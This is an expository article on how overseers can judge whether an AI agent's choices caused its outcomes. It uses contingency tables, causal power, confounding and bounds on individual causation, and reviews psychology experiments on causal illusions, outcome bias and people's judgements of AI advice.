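# Judging whether an AI agent's choices caused its outcomes

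## Outcome frequency, contingency and the question of cause

An AI agent is a software system that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and observing what follows. Companies use agents to answer customers' questions and write code, among other things. When a task succeeds or harm occurs, the person overseeing the agent has to judge how much of the result came from the agent's decisions and how much from chance, circumstances or other people. Statisticians, psychologists and courts worked on the same problem for medicines long before AI agents existed, and most of the concepts in this field come from their work.

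An agent's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. Its *environment* is everything outside it that its actions affect and its observations come from. For a support agent, this includes the customers, the ticketing software and the staff who take over cases it doesn't finish. A *run*, or trajectory, is one complete episode of work, including the actions, observations and final outcome. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) breaks the loop between agent and environment into steps. The state of the world yields an observation, the observation updates the agent's memory, the memory sets the probabilities of the next action, and the action changes the world. Chance can enter at any of these steps, so the outcome depends on both the policy and the environment, and a reader can't tell from the log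 of a single run how much the agent contributed.

Suppose a customer-support agent, A, handles 100 tickets and 80 of them are resolved. Of 100 similar tickets that A leaves alone, 78 are resolved anyway, because the customer finds the answer or a staff member steps in. A second agent, B, works a harder queue, where 30 of the 100 tickets it handles are resolved, compared with 5 of the 100 it leaves alone.

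| | Resolved | Not resolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A acts | 80 (*a*) | 20 (*b*) | 0.80 |
| Agent A leaves the ticket alone | 78 (*c*) | 22 (*d*) | 0.78 |
| Agent B acts | 30 (*a*) | 70 (*b*) | 0.30 |
| Agent B leaves the ticket alone | 5 (*c*) | 95 (*d*) | 0.05 |

Each agent has a four-cell table, lettered here as Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019), in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory*, letter theirs. The *outcome frequency* is how often the outcome occurs overall, whatever the supposed cause did: 158 of 200 tickets in A's queue, 35 of 200 in B's. The *contingency*, written ΔP, is the probability of the outcome with the supposed cause minus its probability without it:

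ΔP = *a*/(*a* + *b*) − *c*/(*c* + *d*)

The contingency is 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 for A and 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 for B. A therefore has a much higher outcome frequency than B but a much lower contingency. With only 100 tickets in each row, A's 0.02 is also well within sampling error (the 95% interval is about −0.09 to 0.13), while B's interval, about 0.15 to 0.35, excludes zero.

The ΔP rule goes back to Jenkins and Ward (1965), whom Liljeholm and Cheng (2007) cite as its source, and psychologists have used it ever since as a standard for assessing causal judgement. Their usual test case is the *null contingency*, where ΔP is zero. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (Chow, Goldwater and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 40 patients, in which 16 of 20 recover with a drug and 16 of 20 recover without it. Recovery is common and the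 drug doesn't make it more likely, yet people who watch such cases one by one tend to credit the drug. This tendency is stronger when patients recover more often, which is known as the outcome-density effect.

### Causal power and the ceiling

ΔP is unfair to agent A in that its highest possible value is lower in A's queue than in B's. Because 78 of every 100 tickets in A's queue would be resolved without the agent, a flawless agent that resolved all 100 would reach a ΔP of only 0.22, compared with 0.95 in B's queue.

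The psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed a measure that allows for this. Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, treats the candidate cause and everything else that might bring about the outcome as two independent sources. Suppose the agent would bring about a resolution with probability *p* whenever it acts, and the background brings one about with probability *w*. A ticket then stays open only if both sources fail, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*). The share resolved when the agent acts is therefore *w* + *p*(1 − *w*). Subtracting the share resolved without the agent, which is just *w*, leaves ΔP = *p*(1 − *w*), and so

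*p* = ΔP / (1 − *w*)

Cheng calls *p* the causal power of a generative cause, one that produces an outcome instead of preventing it. It is 0.02/0.22, or about 0.09, for A and 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26, for B. The division adjusts each agent's contribution for how much room it had to raise the outcome's frequency. B's causal power is still about three times A's, but its ΔP was more than twelve times A's.

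At the ceiling, where the outcome always occurs even without the candidate cause, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is rightly undefined. Cheng describes an allergy test in which her doctor scratched her back and put a food sample on each scratch. Hives appeared at every scratch, including those with no food, because she was allergic to scratching. ΔP was zero for every food, but clearing the foods would have been a mistake, since the test could not have come out any other way. Likewise, if every ticket in an agent's queue resolves itself, the agent's ΔP of zero is not evidence that it is useless.

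For a cause that prevents an outcome, the correction is reversed. Preventive power is −ΔP divided by *w*, and the data are uninformative when the outcome would never occur anyway. For example, a week with no attempted fraud cannot show whether a fraud filter works. *Why Causation Need not Follow From Statistical Association*, an article on these limits, reports an experiment in which people without training in experimental design reasoned in line with both principles.

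Liljeholm and Cheng argue that the extra assumptions make it possible to apply an estimate from one context coherently in another. Suppose an operator moves B to A's easier queue. Adding B's ΔP to the background rate there would predict that 103% of tickets get resolved. Using B's causal power instead gives 0.78 + 0.26 × 0.22, or about 84%, slightly better than A does in that queue. That forecast depends on the assumption of independence. If B mostly succeeds with simple questions that customers in the easy queue would have sorted out themselves, it will add less than the formula predicts. And if B sometimes prevents the resolution of a ticket that would otherwise have been resolved, *p* measures B's net effect rather than how often it helps. According to Buehner, Cheng and Clifford (2003), in *From Covariation to Causation*, most psychologists in the area accept causal power as an account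 of how people ought to infer causes, but some, including Lober and Shanks, doubt that people actually judge that way.

### Observing and intervening

The reasoning so far assumes that the two sets of tickets are similar. We use the 100 tickets that A left alone to estimate what would have happened to the 100 it handled if A had left those alone too. If the two sets differ in some other way, ΔP also reflects that difference.

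Suppose an agent has no effect on whether tickets are resolved. Of 200 tickets, half are easy and half are hard, and 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones get resolved regardless of who handles them. The routing software sends the agent 80 easy tickets and 20 hard ones, and leaves 20 easy and 80 hard ones in the ordinary queue. Of the agent's tickets, 72 + 4 = 76 are resolved, compared with 18 + 16 = 34 in the ordinary queue. ΔP is therefore 0.76 − 0.34 = 0.42 for an agent that has no effect, although it is zero among the easy tickets and among the hard ones when each group is measured separately. Fin, which sells a support agent, warns buyers in *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* that resolving 85% of password resets is a different problem from resolving 65% of all inbound queries.

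This is *confounding*, in which something other than the agent influences the outcome and also differs between cases with and without the agent. It can also make a useful agent look harmful. Dawid and Musio's *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) describes a doctor who gives one of two equally good treatments to the patients he considers sicker, so that the treatment appears to do worse. An analyst who knows how the doctor chose, and has data on the patient characteristics he used, can still compare similar patients. If either is missing, the analyst needs further assumptions to draw the causal conclusion. The same applies to routing software, although its rules can be read.

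The cleaner remedy is to choose which tickets the agent acts on. Statisticians use different notation for observing and intervening. P(resolved | agent acted) is the share of tickets resolved among those the agent happened to act on. P(resolved | do(agent acts)) is the share that would be resolved if someone made the agent act, overriding whatever normally determines whether it does. When a coin toss assigns the tickets, the two are equal because the toss is unrelated to how hard a ticket is. A ΔP computed from such tickets therefore estimates a causal effect.

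An experiment by Déletang and colleagues shows how badly observation can fail even with perfect records. They put trained agents into a small simulated T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. In the original mazes, the floor, grass or sand, always matched the side the reward was on. Two agents looked equally competent in these mazes, each going left with probability 0.996 when the reward was on the left. The researchers then placed the reward at random, independently of the floor. An agent that had trained on mazes with every combination of floor and side still went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was there. For an agent that had trained only on the matched mazes, the probability fell to 0.536, close to a coin toss, because it had been following the floor. No amount of further observation in the matched mazes would have told the two agents apart. The researchers were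 asking what drove the agents' choices, whereas the ticket example asks what the choices bring about, but the same logic applies.

### When the "without" cells are empty

Many deployed agents act on every case. Then *c* and *d* are both zero, so the second term of ΔP is undefined (0/0), and the overseer can calculate an outcome frequency but not a contingency. If A handled all 200 tickets and 160 were resolved, nobody could tell from those numbers whether A did excellent work or the tickets were easy and A contributed nothing.

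Commercial figures often have this form. When Kelsea asked in Intercom's forum *What is considered a good Fin resolution rate?*, a support engineer there replied that a good rate generally starts at around 30 to 50%. The engineer added that a resolution counts when the customer clicks to confirm that the answer helped or leaves without asking anything further, so the count presumably includes some customers who gave up. Even an accurate count of satisfied customers would fill only the top row of the table.

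The "without" row can also lose cases in a well-designed experiment, and randomisation protects against confounding only among the cases that people are willing to submit to it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had 57 experienced open-source developers list their tasks in advance, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. In surveys, 30 to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Developers who had taken part in an earlier study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, since the withheld tasks are likely to be those where AI helps most, but it calls its data very weak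 evidence of how large.

Filling the row requires deciding what "without" means. The *contrast* is whatever replaces the agent's choice when one asks what would have happened otherwise. For a support ticket it might be silence, a human reply, last year's chatbot or a different answer from the same agent, and ΔP can differ for each. Choosing among them is part of designing the comparison. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) states two conditions for a contrast to give a definite answer. Each option must be a single well-specified intervention, and what happens to one case must not depend on how the others are treated. The ticket example may well violate the second condition. If A takes half the queue, the staff have more time for the other half, so some of A's benefit turns up among the 78 and ΔP understates what A does for the company.

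### The average and the single case

Even a perfectly estimated ΔP shows only whether an agent's choices raise the chance of such outcomes in general. An overseer looking at one deleted database or one delighted customer usually wants to know whether a particular choice produced that outcome. Dawid and Musio call the first question one about the effects of causes and the second one about the causes of effects.

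Dawid and Musio use the example of a lawsuit in the United States, in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court found the general claim unproven for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg and open to consideration only at 80 mg. It also found the individual claim unproven for the two women whose cases it examined closely. Dawid and Musio point out that the individual question is odd because everyone already knows that the woman took the drug and that she fell ill. The uncertainty is about the relation between the two events, which depends on something nobody can observe, namely how she would have fared without the drug (lawyers ask whether she would have escaped the illness "but for" taking it).

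Data on many cases can still put bounds on the answer. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the tightest possible bounds on the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both occurred. With no confounding, the lower bound is ΔP divided by the outcome's probability with the cause, or zero if ΔP is negative. The upper bound is the probability of no outcome without the cause, divided by the same quantity and capped at 1. If the shares in the table are exact, the probability that a resolved ticket handled by A was resolved because of A is between 0.025 and 0.275. For B, it is between 0.83 and 1.

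A's case shows why the gap exists. A may have rescued 2 tickets that would otherwise have failed and spoiled none, in which case it caused 2 of its 80 resolutions. Or it may have rescued 22 and spoiled 20 that would have been resolved without it, in which case it caused 22 of the 80. Both accounts yield exactly 80 resolutions with the agent and 78 without. We can't tell which account is true from any amount of this kind of data, randomised or not, because no ticket is ever both handled by the agent and left alone. If we assume that the agent never spoils a ticket, the probability equals the lower bound, but that is a bold assumption for an agent that can send a customer the wrong refund.

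A null contingency therefore does not settle whether an action caused the outcome in a particular case. In the drug example, where 16 of 20 patients recovered in each group, the probability that the drug cured a given patient who took it and recovered lies between zero and 0.25. The drug may have cured up to 4 of those 16 patients if it also kept as many others ill. Likewise, an agent that does not raise the average number of accidents may still have caused the one under investigation. Narrowing the range requires knowing more about how the outcome came about. Dawid and Musio show that data on other variables, such as the patient's characteristics before treatment, can tighten the bounds, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the analyst knows only part of the causal structure.

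## Why frequent outcomes look caused

Psychologists study how people judge a null contingency by showing them cases one at a time and asking for a judgement at the end. In *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* (Shankar, Byrom and colleagues, 2024), each participant played a doctor testing a medicine for an invented illness. Every trial began with a picture of a sick patient. A second picture showed whether the patient got the medicine, and three seconds later a third showed whether the patient had recovered. After 40 patients, the participant rated the medicine on a slider from 0 (not effective at all) to 100 (perfectly effective). Patients recovered equally often with and without the medicine, so the correct answer was 0.

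In other versions, participants choose on each trial whether to apply the supposed cause. *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (1979), by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, describes the best-known of these. On each of 40 trials, a student decided whether to press a button and then saw whether a green light came on. In some conditions, the light was just as likely to come on without a press. The students still tended to think they had some control over it, and they reported more control when the light came on more often. Psychologists now use the term *causal illusion* for the belief that one event causes another when the second is just as likely without the first.

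Alloy and Abramson also found that depressed students were less prone to the error, a pattern later called depressive realism. This finding is less secure, because *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* reports no difference between depressed and nondepressed participants, who all misjudged their control.

### Two ways to multiply coincidences

The students' sense of control rose with the frequency of the light because of the outcome-density effect. The *cause-density effect* is the equivalent for the supposed cause, which people judge to be more effective when it is present more often, although ΔP is the same. Shankar and colleagues tested both effects with sets of 40 patients such as these:

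| Frequent recovery | Recovered | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 16 (*a*) | 4 (*b*) |
| No medicine | 16 (*c*) | 4 (*d*) |

| Frequent treatment | Recovered | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 16 (*a*) | 16 (*b*) |
| No medicine | 4 (*c*) | 4 (*d*) |

The first table has the same numbers as the earlier drug example, and ΔP is zero in both tables (16/32 − 4/8 in the second). When a cause and an outcome are unrelated, the share of trials on which they coincide is the product of their frequencies. In both tables that is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 16 of 40 patients. If the frequent event happened 20% of the time instead of 80%, only 4 patients would both take the medicine and recover.

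With 85 participants, raising the recovery rate from 20% to 80% moved the mean rating from 18.6 to 43.7. Raising the share of patients on the medicine by the same amount moved it from 31.3 to 43.5, about half as far. Two more experiments, with 96 and 97 participants, gave similar results. The effect of changing the share on the medicine was also less reliable, and was not statistically significant among people who had done the recovery-rate version in a session at least three days earlier.

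Shankar and colleagues tested whether outcomes have more influence only because people see them last. In some sessions, they reversed the order and showed the recovery before the treatment. The effects hardly changed, so someone who learns of an agent's failure before reading the log should not expect that order to reduce the failure's influence on their judgment.

When a cause and an outcome are both frequent, they often occur together even if they are unrelated. If each occurs on 75% of trials, they coincide by chance on about 56% of trials. An overseer sees roughly this pattern when an agent handles nearly every ticket in an easy queue, where most tickets get resolved.

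### How much comes from the rating scale

The correct answer in those experiments was also the lowest one available, so participants could report a mistaken belief that the medicine helped but not that it did slight harm. Suppose people's impressions are unbiased and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. If everyone with a negative impression answers 0, the mean rating is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, so noise alone would look like a causal illusion.

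*Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (Ng, Lee and Lovibond, 2023) measured how much the rating scale affects causal judgments. Participants watched a machine that had a light and sometimes gave a man an electric shock. The researchers avoided medicines because people expect those to work. After 32 trials with a ΔP of zero, one group rated the light from 0 (no effect) to 100 (definitely causes shock). The other group's scale ran from −100 (definitely prevents shock) to 100, with "no effect" in the middle.

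| Frequency of light and of shock | Participants | Mean, 0 to 100 | Mean, −100 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% each | 119 | 56.8 | 39.3 |
| 50% each | 239 | 43.0 | 17.0 |

On the two-sided scale, the illusion was about 70% of its apparent size when both events were frequent and about 40% when they were not. Both means were still clearly above zero.

The missing negative answers explain only part of the gap. The two-sided ratings in the second experiment had a standard deviation of 37. If they were normally distributed, replacing the negative ones with 0 would raise the mean from 17 to about 25, well short of 43. Ng and colleagues also suggest that people avoid the ends of rating scales, and that someone who answers at random averages 50 on a one-sided scale but 0 on a two-sided one. The wording may also have mattered, because only the second group's question mentioned prevention. In an earlier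 experiment that Ng and colleagues describe, people using a one-sided scale became more accurate once the instructions stated that the relationship could be positive or negative.

The objection is therefore serious for estimates of the illusion's size, but less serious for the outcome-density effect. Noise of the same size raises the mean for rare outcomes as well as frequent ones, so it doesn't explain a 25-point difference between them. The effect also appears on two-sided scales. Chow and colleagues found it in their 2024 experiments on instruction, in two samples of about 250 people each, where the recovery rate accounted for roughly a fifth of the variance in ratings. Their evidence for the cause-density effect is only correlational, because participants chose how often to give the drug. Those who gave it to more patients rated it higher.

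The outcome-density effect also appears when outcomes vary by degree instead of simply occurring or not. In their 2019 experiments, Chow and colleagues showed participants each patient's improvement as a bar between 0 and 100. In one experiment, with 112 participants, the effect was equally large whether the bars always stopped at exactly 20 or 80 or varied around those values. In another, with 56 participants, the bars took any value from 1 to 99, averaging 68 in one group and 32 in the other, whether or not the patient had taken the drug. On a scale from −100 to 100, the first group rated the useless drug at 33.6 and the second at 16.5. These varying outcomes are closer to the results of most work by AI agents, which are better or worse by degrees.

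### Explanations

Perhaps people take all four kinds of trial into account but give them unequal weight. According to Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, a meta-analysis by Perales and Shanks found that coincidences (*a*) count most in people's judgements, followed by *b*, *c* and *d*. A simple version of such a rule adds up the evidence for a cause and subtracts the evidence against it:

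score = *w*ₐ*a* − *w*ᵦ*b* − *w*꜀*c* + *w*ᵈ*d*

The score is zero for both of the tables above when the weights are equal. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, chosen only for illustration, it is 24 when recovery is frequent and −24 when recovery is rare. It is 12 when treatment is frequent and −12 when treatment is rare. Outcome density therefore has twice the influence of cause density, which is close to what Shankar and colleagues observed. In their design, the outcome-density effect is larger whenever *b* has more weight than *c*. The rule doesn't explain why the weights differ, and Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that attention, memory or expectation could be responsible.

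The experiments by Ng and colleagues suggest where the process goes wrong. When the light and the shock each occurred on half the trials, participants estimated that the man would get 53 shocks in 100 trials with the light on and 47 with it off, when the true figure was 50 for both. They had learned the two probabilities almost correctly but still judged, on average, that the light caused shocks, so the main error seems to be in how they combined them. When both events occurred on 75% of trials, participants had seen only 8 trials without the light, and they estimated the rate of shocks without it at 45 in 100 instead of 75. A second problem, then, is that people learn little about what happens without a cause when the cause is frequent.

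Associative theories explain the illusion as unfinished learning. In the model that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972, each cue has a link to the outcome with strength *V*, and this strength changes only when the outcome differs from what the cues predicted:

Δ*V* = αβ(λ − Σ*V*)

Here Δ*V* is the change in a cue's strength after a trial, λ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, Σ*V* is the combined strength of all the cues present, and α and β are learning rates. One of the cues is the background situation, which is present on every trial. Barberia and colleagues simulated the model with α at 0.4 for a drug and 0.2 for the background, and β at 0.6. If the first patient takes the drug and recovers, Σ*V* is still 0, so the drug gains 0.4 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.24 and the background gains 0.12. If the next patient recovers without the drug, only the background gains, by 0.12 × (1 − 0.12),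 or about 0.11. As such recoveries accumulate, the background begins to predict recovery by itself and the drug's strength falls back towards zero. The model therefore predicts both density effects early in training, but no illusion once people have seen enough cases.

Barberia and colleagues tested this prediction with 150 psychology students. Three quarters of the patients took a useless drug, and three quarters recovered whether or not they took it. Half of the students rated the drug after 48 patients and the other half after 288. The longer training made no detectable difference to the ratings. The 288-patient group's mean rating was 55.3 out of 100, slightly above the other group's, and the data were about five times more likely if training length had no effect than under the alternative the researchers tested. The ratings can't be reconciled with the model by supposing that the students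 had finished learning after 48 patients, because in the model the strength is zero once learning is finished. The students also kept learning after that point. Before seeing each result, they predicted whether the patient would recover. For untreated patients, the 48-patient group predicted recovery 50% of the time, while the 288-patient group predicted it 73% of the time over the last 48 trials, close to the true rate of 75%. The students in the longer training had largely learned how often patients recover without the drug, but they still gave the drug credit for recoveries.

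Frequent outcomes might also create a response bias, changing how people answer without changing what they perceive. Someone who has watched many recoveries may need less persuading to call a drug effective. The 2019 experiments by Chow and colleagues fit this idea fairly well. In the experiment with bars of any length, participants predicted about 5 points more improvement for treated patients than for untreated ones, and this gap was no larger when improvement was generally high. Only their final ratings of the drug showed the outcome-density effect. But a bias in the final ratings can't explain the 5-point gap, so response bias is at most part of the explanation.

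Some researchers argue that the judgements are more sensible than they look. Blanco and Matute (2019), in *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, ask readers to imagine that three of ten patients recover after taking a new medicine. That would be impressive for cancer but poor for flu, because nearly everyone recovers from flu anyway. It is therefore reasonable to interpret the same data differently depending on the illness.

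Giving extra weight to coincidences can also be reasonable when causes and outcomes are rare. Suppose a cause and an outcome each occur on 10% of trials. If they are unrelated, they coincide on 1% of trials. If they are related strongly enough to coincide on 5%, each coincidence is five times as likely as it would be if they were unrelated, so it is strong evidence that they are related. Trials with neither event make up 85% of the total if the two are related and 81% if they aren't, so each of these trials is almost uninformative. People who are used to rare causes and outcomes therefore have good reason to focus on coincidences, and they may keep doing so in experiments where both are common.

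Blanco and Matute tested whether expectations matter by inventing a subject that nobody knew anything about. Participants sprayed alien eggs with a chemical that supposedly caused a mutation. In the first experiment, with 65 people, 70% of the eggs mutated, sprayed or not. Participants who had first seen 20 untreated eggs, 14 of which mutated, rated the spray at 33 out of 100, compared with 51 for those who had seen none. In the second experiment, with 130 people, only 30% of the eggs mutated. Participants who had learned to expect this rated the spray at 32, compared with 24 for the rest. Both results are in the direction that the Bayesian argument predicts, although the second is only just statistically significant. They also asked participants whether each kind of trial was "coincidence" or "evidence", and the answers did not clearly differ between the groups. Expectations evidently affect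 the judgement, but it is uncertain whether they do so by changing the weights.

Another partial defence is that people may be trying to estimate causal power, which is ΔP divided by the room left for improvement. Suppose they misperceive a ΔP of zero as 0.05 or −0.05, equally often. When 80% of patients recover unaided, the positive error becomes a causal power of 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, while the negative error becomes a preventive power of only 0.05/0.8, or about 0.06. Unbiased noise therefore produces a favourable average when outcomes are frequent. It should also produce an unfavourable average when they are rare, but Chow and colleagues found a positive mean of 16.5 in their low-improvement group. Shankar and colleagues add that this approach does not explain the cause-density effect.

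In short experiments, the small number of trials supports the view that people's ratings are reasonable. After 48 patients with the frequencies that Barberia and colleagues used, the 95% interval for ΔP runs from about −0.28 to 0.28, so someone who expects medicines to work can reasonably keep believing that this one helps a little. After 288 patients, the interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.12, and a reasonable person's rating should have fallen, but the students' ratings did not. Prior beliefs and scarce data may account for some of the illusion, but this result is hard to explain without some error in how people weigh the evidence.

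### What weakens the illusion

Seeing more cases didn't help by itself, but students rated the drug as less effective when they were also questioned repeatedly. The students who rated the drug after 48 patients went on to see the remaining 240. After every 48 patients, they rated the drug's effectiveness and estimated how many of 100 new patients would recover with it and how many would recover without it. Their final mean rating was 43.8, compared with 55.3 for the students who had seen the same patients but answered only once. Over the six rounds, the first group's estimate of recovery without the drug rose, while their estimate of recovery with it stayed the same. Barberia and colleagues suspect that asking for both estimates led the students to compare them. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of rating the drug repeatedly, and the evidence for the difference between the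 groups is modest.

Explaining the logic of a controlled trial has a smaller effect. In the 2024 experiments by Chow and colleagues, participants decided which of 40 patients should get a useless drug. Some first read a screen of text on why researchers compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the second experiment, the instructed participants also judged three claims by fictitious drug companies and received feedback. Across both experiments, instruction lowered ratings by 7.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100 (95% interval 0.5 to 14.2).

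Instructed participants gave the drug to fewer patients and so saw more of what happened without it, which accounted for about 3.5 of those points. The remaining effect was estimated at a reduction of 3.9 points, with an interval from a reduction of about 10 points to an increase of about 2. Chow and colleagues conclude that the change in behaviour accounts for the whole benefit, because the remaining effect was not statistically significant. That seems too strong, since the estimate is slightly larger than the part they credit and the interval is wide.

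In a later experiment, Chow and colleagues showed all the results on a single screen instead of one patient at a time. The instructions then reduced the illusion directly, although instructed participants still credited the useless drug when recovery was frequent. An overseer can similarly view an agent's cases together by putting them in a four-cell table before judging them.

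## Errors of people and language models when they judge AI systems

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians a task similar to those in the earlier experiments and added an AI system whose output was wrong. The earlier experiments did not involve an AI system or set out to test professionals.

### Physicians and a mistaken AI label

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented illness, one at a time. According to the instructions, an AI system had classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether that patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The labels were meaningless, because the chance of recovery with the drug was the same in both groups, and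 so was the chance without it.

In Experiment 1, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In Experiment 2, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% |
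| Experiment 1: mean rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: mean rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The ratings hardly differ between the experiments, although ΔP fell from 0.5 to zero. For the high-sensitivity group, both mean ratings are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. We would expect this if the physicians judged the drug mostly by how often treated patients recovered and gave little weight to untreated patients. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the low-sensitivity group received much lower ratings with the same recovery rate. The one-sided scale probably also inflated the ratings, but it doesn't explain a gap of about 20 points between two groups that responded identically.

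By following the AI's label, the physicians changed the evidence they saw. At the average rates in Experiment 2, a physician treated about 23 of the 30 high-sensitivity patients and 11 of the 30 others. Because 70% of patients recovered whether or not they were treated, the physician saw about 16 recoveries after treatment in the first group and 8 in the second. Only 6 or 7 high-sensitivity patients went untreated, so the physician had little chance to notice that untreated patients recovered just as often. This is the cause-density effect, but here the AI's label influenced how often the cause was present. The weighted rule from the previous section, with its illustrative weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, gives a score of about 37 for the high-sensitivity group and about 0 for the other.

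In Experiment 1, following the label also made it look accurate. The drug worked, so the group that received it more often had more recoveries, about 19 out of 30 compared with 14 in the other group. A physician who checked the AI by counting recoveries in each group would have concluded that it was right. To find the mistake, the physician had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients.

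Physicians who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it higher. In Experiment 2, the correlation was 0.57 for the low-sensitivity group and 0.23 for the high-sensitivity group. In Experiment 1, the correlations were 0.40 and a statistically non-significant 0.15. These results fit the explanation above, but Vinas and colleagues point out that their design can't prove it. Physicians chose how often to give the drug, so believing that it worked may have led them to give it more often, rather than the reverse.

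Trusting the label at first was reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the illness, their training encourages them to follow established classification systems, and nobody told them whether this AI had been validated. The ratings they gave after 60 patients are harder to defend. If a physician in Experiment 2 treated patients at the average rates and pooled the two groups, the 95% interval for ΔP would run from about −0.23 to 0.23. That is consistent with a small benefit, but not with a drug that is more than "moderately effective", the scale's description of 50.

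Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with anonymous internet users. Medical training evidently doesn't prevent the error, although nobody has compared the two populations in one experiment. The instructions in the 2025 study didn't explicitly say that an AI had made the classification, so the cause may be trust in labels generally more than trust in AI. In Experiment 1, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they found this system predicted how often they gave the drug.

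For someone overseeing an agent, the main limit of these experiments is that the physicians rated a drug, not how much control the AI had over the patients' recovery. The AI also only attached labels. The experiments show how an AI's advice can distort the evidence people need to evaluate that advice, but they don't measure how far people over-credit an agent for outcomes that would have happened anyway.

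### Ratings that depend on luck

*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) uses people's ratings of an AI system itself. It reanalyses two experiments in which participants searched a series of locations with a simulated robot. The robot entered each location first and advised the participant whether to put on protective gear. The gear neutralised any threat, but a participant who entered a dangerous location without it died in the game. Participants were rewarded for both speed and survival.

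The experimenters had scripted the robot's sensor readings, which fixed the sequence of correct and incorrect advice. Among people with the same version of the robot, differences in results therefore came from their own decisions to follow or ignore it. Afterwards, they rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on seven-point scales. Gurney and colleagues fitted this regression to each rating:

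rating = β₀ + β꜀ × (share of decisions that were correct) + βբ × (share of advice followed) + terms for the version of the robot

If people rated only the robot's behaviour, β꜀ should be zero. The estimates were as follows, with an asterisk for those that were statistically significant:

| Rating | β꜀ in Study 1 | β꜀ in Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 3.02* (199 people) | 4.52* (159 people) |
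| Integrity | 1.91* (199 people) | −0.71 (159 people) |
| Ability | 0.12 (78 people) | 3.03* (159 people) |

Each coefficient is the predicted change in the rating between someone who got every decision wrong and someone who got every decision right. One more correct decision therefore goes with a 0.126-point increase in rated benevolence in Study 1, which had 24 decisions, and a 0.100-point increase in Study 2, which had 45. Only the benevolence result appears in both studies. The null result for ability in Study 1 is weak evidence, because few people completed that questionnaire. In Study 2, the ability coefficient was significant, but adding the two behavioural variables improved the model's fit only slightly (p = 0.079). The integrity result did not recur in Study 2, and the integrity scale had only three questions.

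The regression holds constant how often people followed the robot, so β꜀ compares people who followed it equally often. Suppose the robot is right at 36 of 45 locations and two people each follow its advice 36 times. One follows all the right advice and none of the wrong advice, and makes 45 correct decisions. The other follows 4 of the wrong recommendations and ignores 4 of the right ones, and makes 37. In such comparisons, the people with fewer correct decisions always followed more of the robot's bad advice. They rated the robot lower, although it had given the same bad advice to everyone with that version. For the two people in this example, the Study 2 coefficient predicts a 0.8-point difference in benevolence ratings.

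Gurney and colleagues suggest that people's feelings about how the mission went affected how they judged the robot. Their data can't confirm this. Nobody assigned participants to do well or badly, so someone who paid closer attention might have both spotted the bad advice and thought more highly of the robot. The researchers had collected the data to study how a robot should explain itself and had not planned this analysis. Gurney and colleagues propose a test that would keep performance the same for everyone and vary people's mood.

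If the effect is causal, it resembles *outcome bias*, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this bias in 1988 with cases such as a physician who decides to operate on a patient despite a known risk of death. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 2,058 people in the United States. Some participants read about an operation that succeeded, and others read about one that carried a lower risk but failed. The lower risk made the second decision easier to justify, but people rated it worse. The bias appeared again when the same people answered about four weeks later.

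An outcome can be evidence of how good a decision was. Suppose half of a group of agents are careful and fail at 10% of their tasks, while the other half are careless and fail at 40%. An overseer who knows only that an agent failed at a task should put the probability that it is careless at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. But if the log shows what the agent knew and that it chose the option with the best odds, the failure adds almost no information about the quality of that choice. The physician case gives the risk in advance for this reason. Outcome bias is therefore easiest to establish when the evaluator knows everything the decision-maker knew.

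### Causal illusions in language models

Agents produce more runs than people can read, so developers increasingly use a language model, called a judge, to grade the runs. A judge can process a long log without getting tired, but it learned from text written by people and may make the same errors they do.

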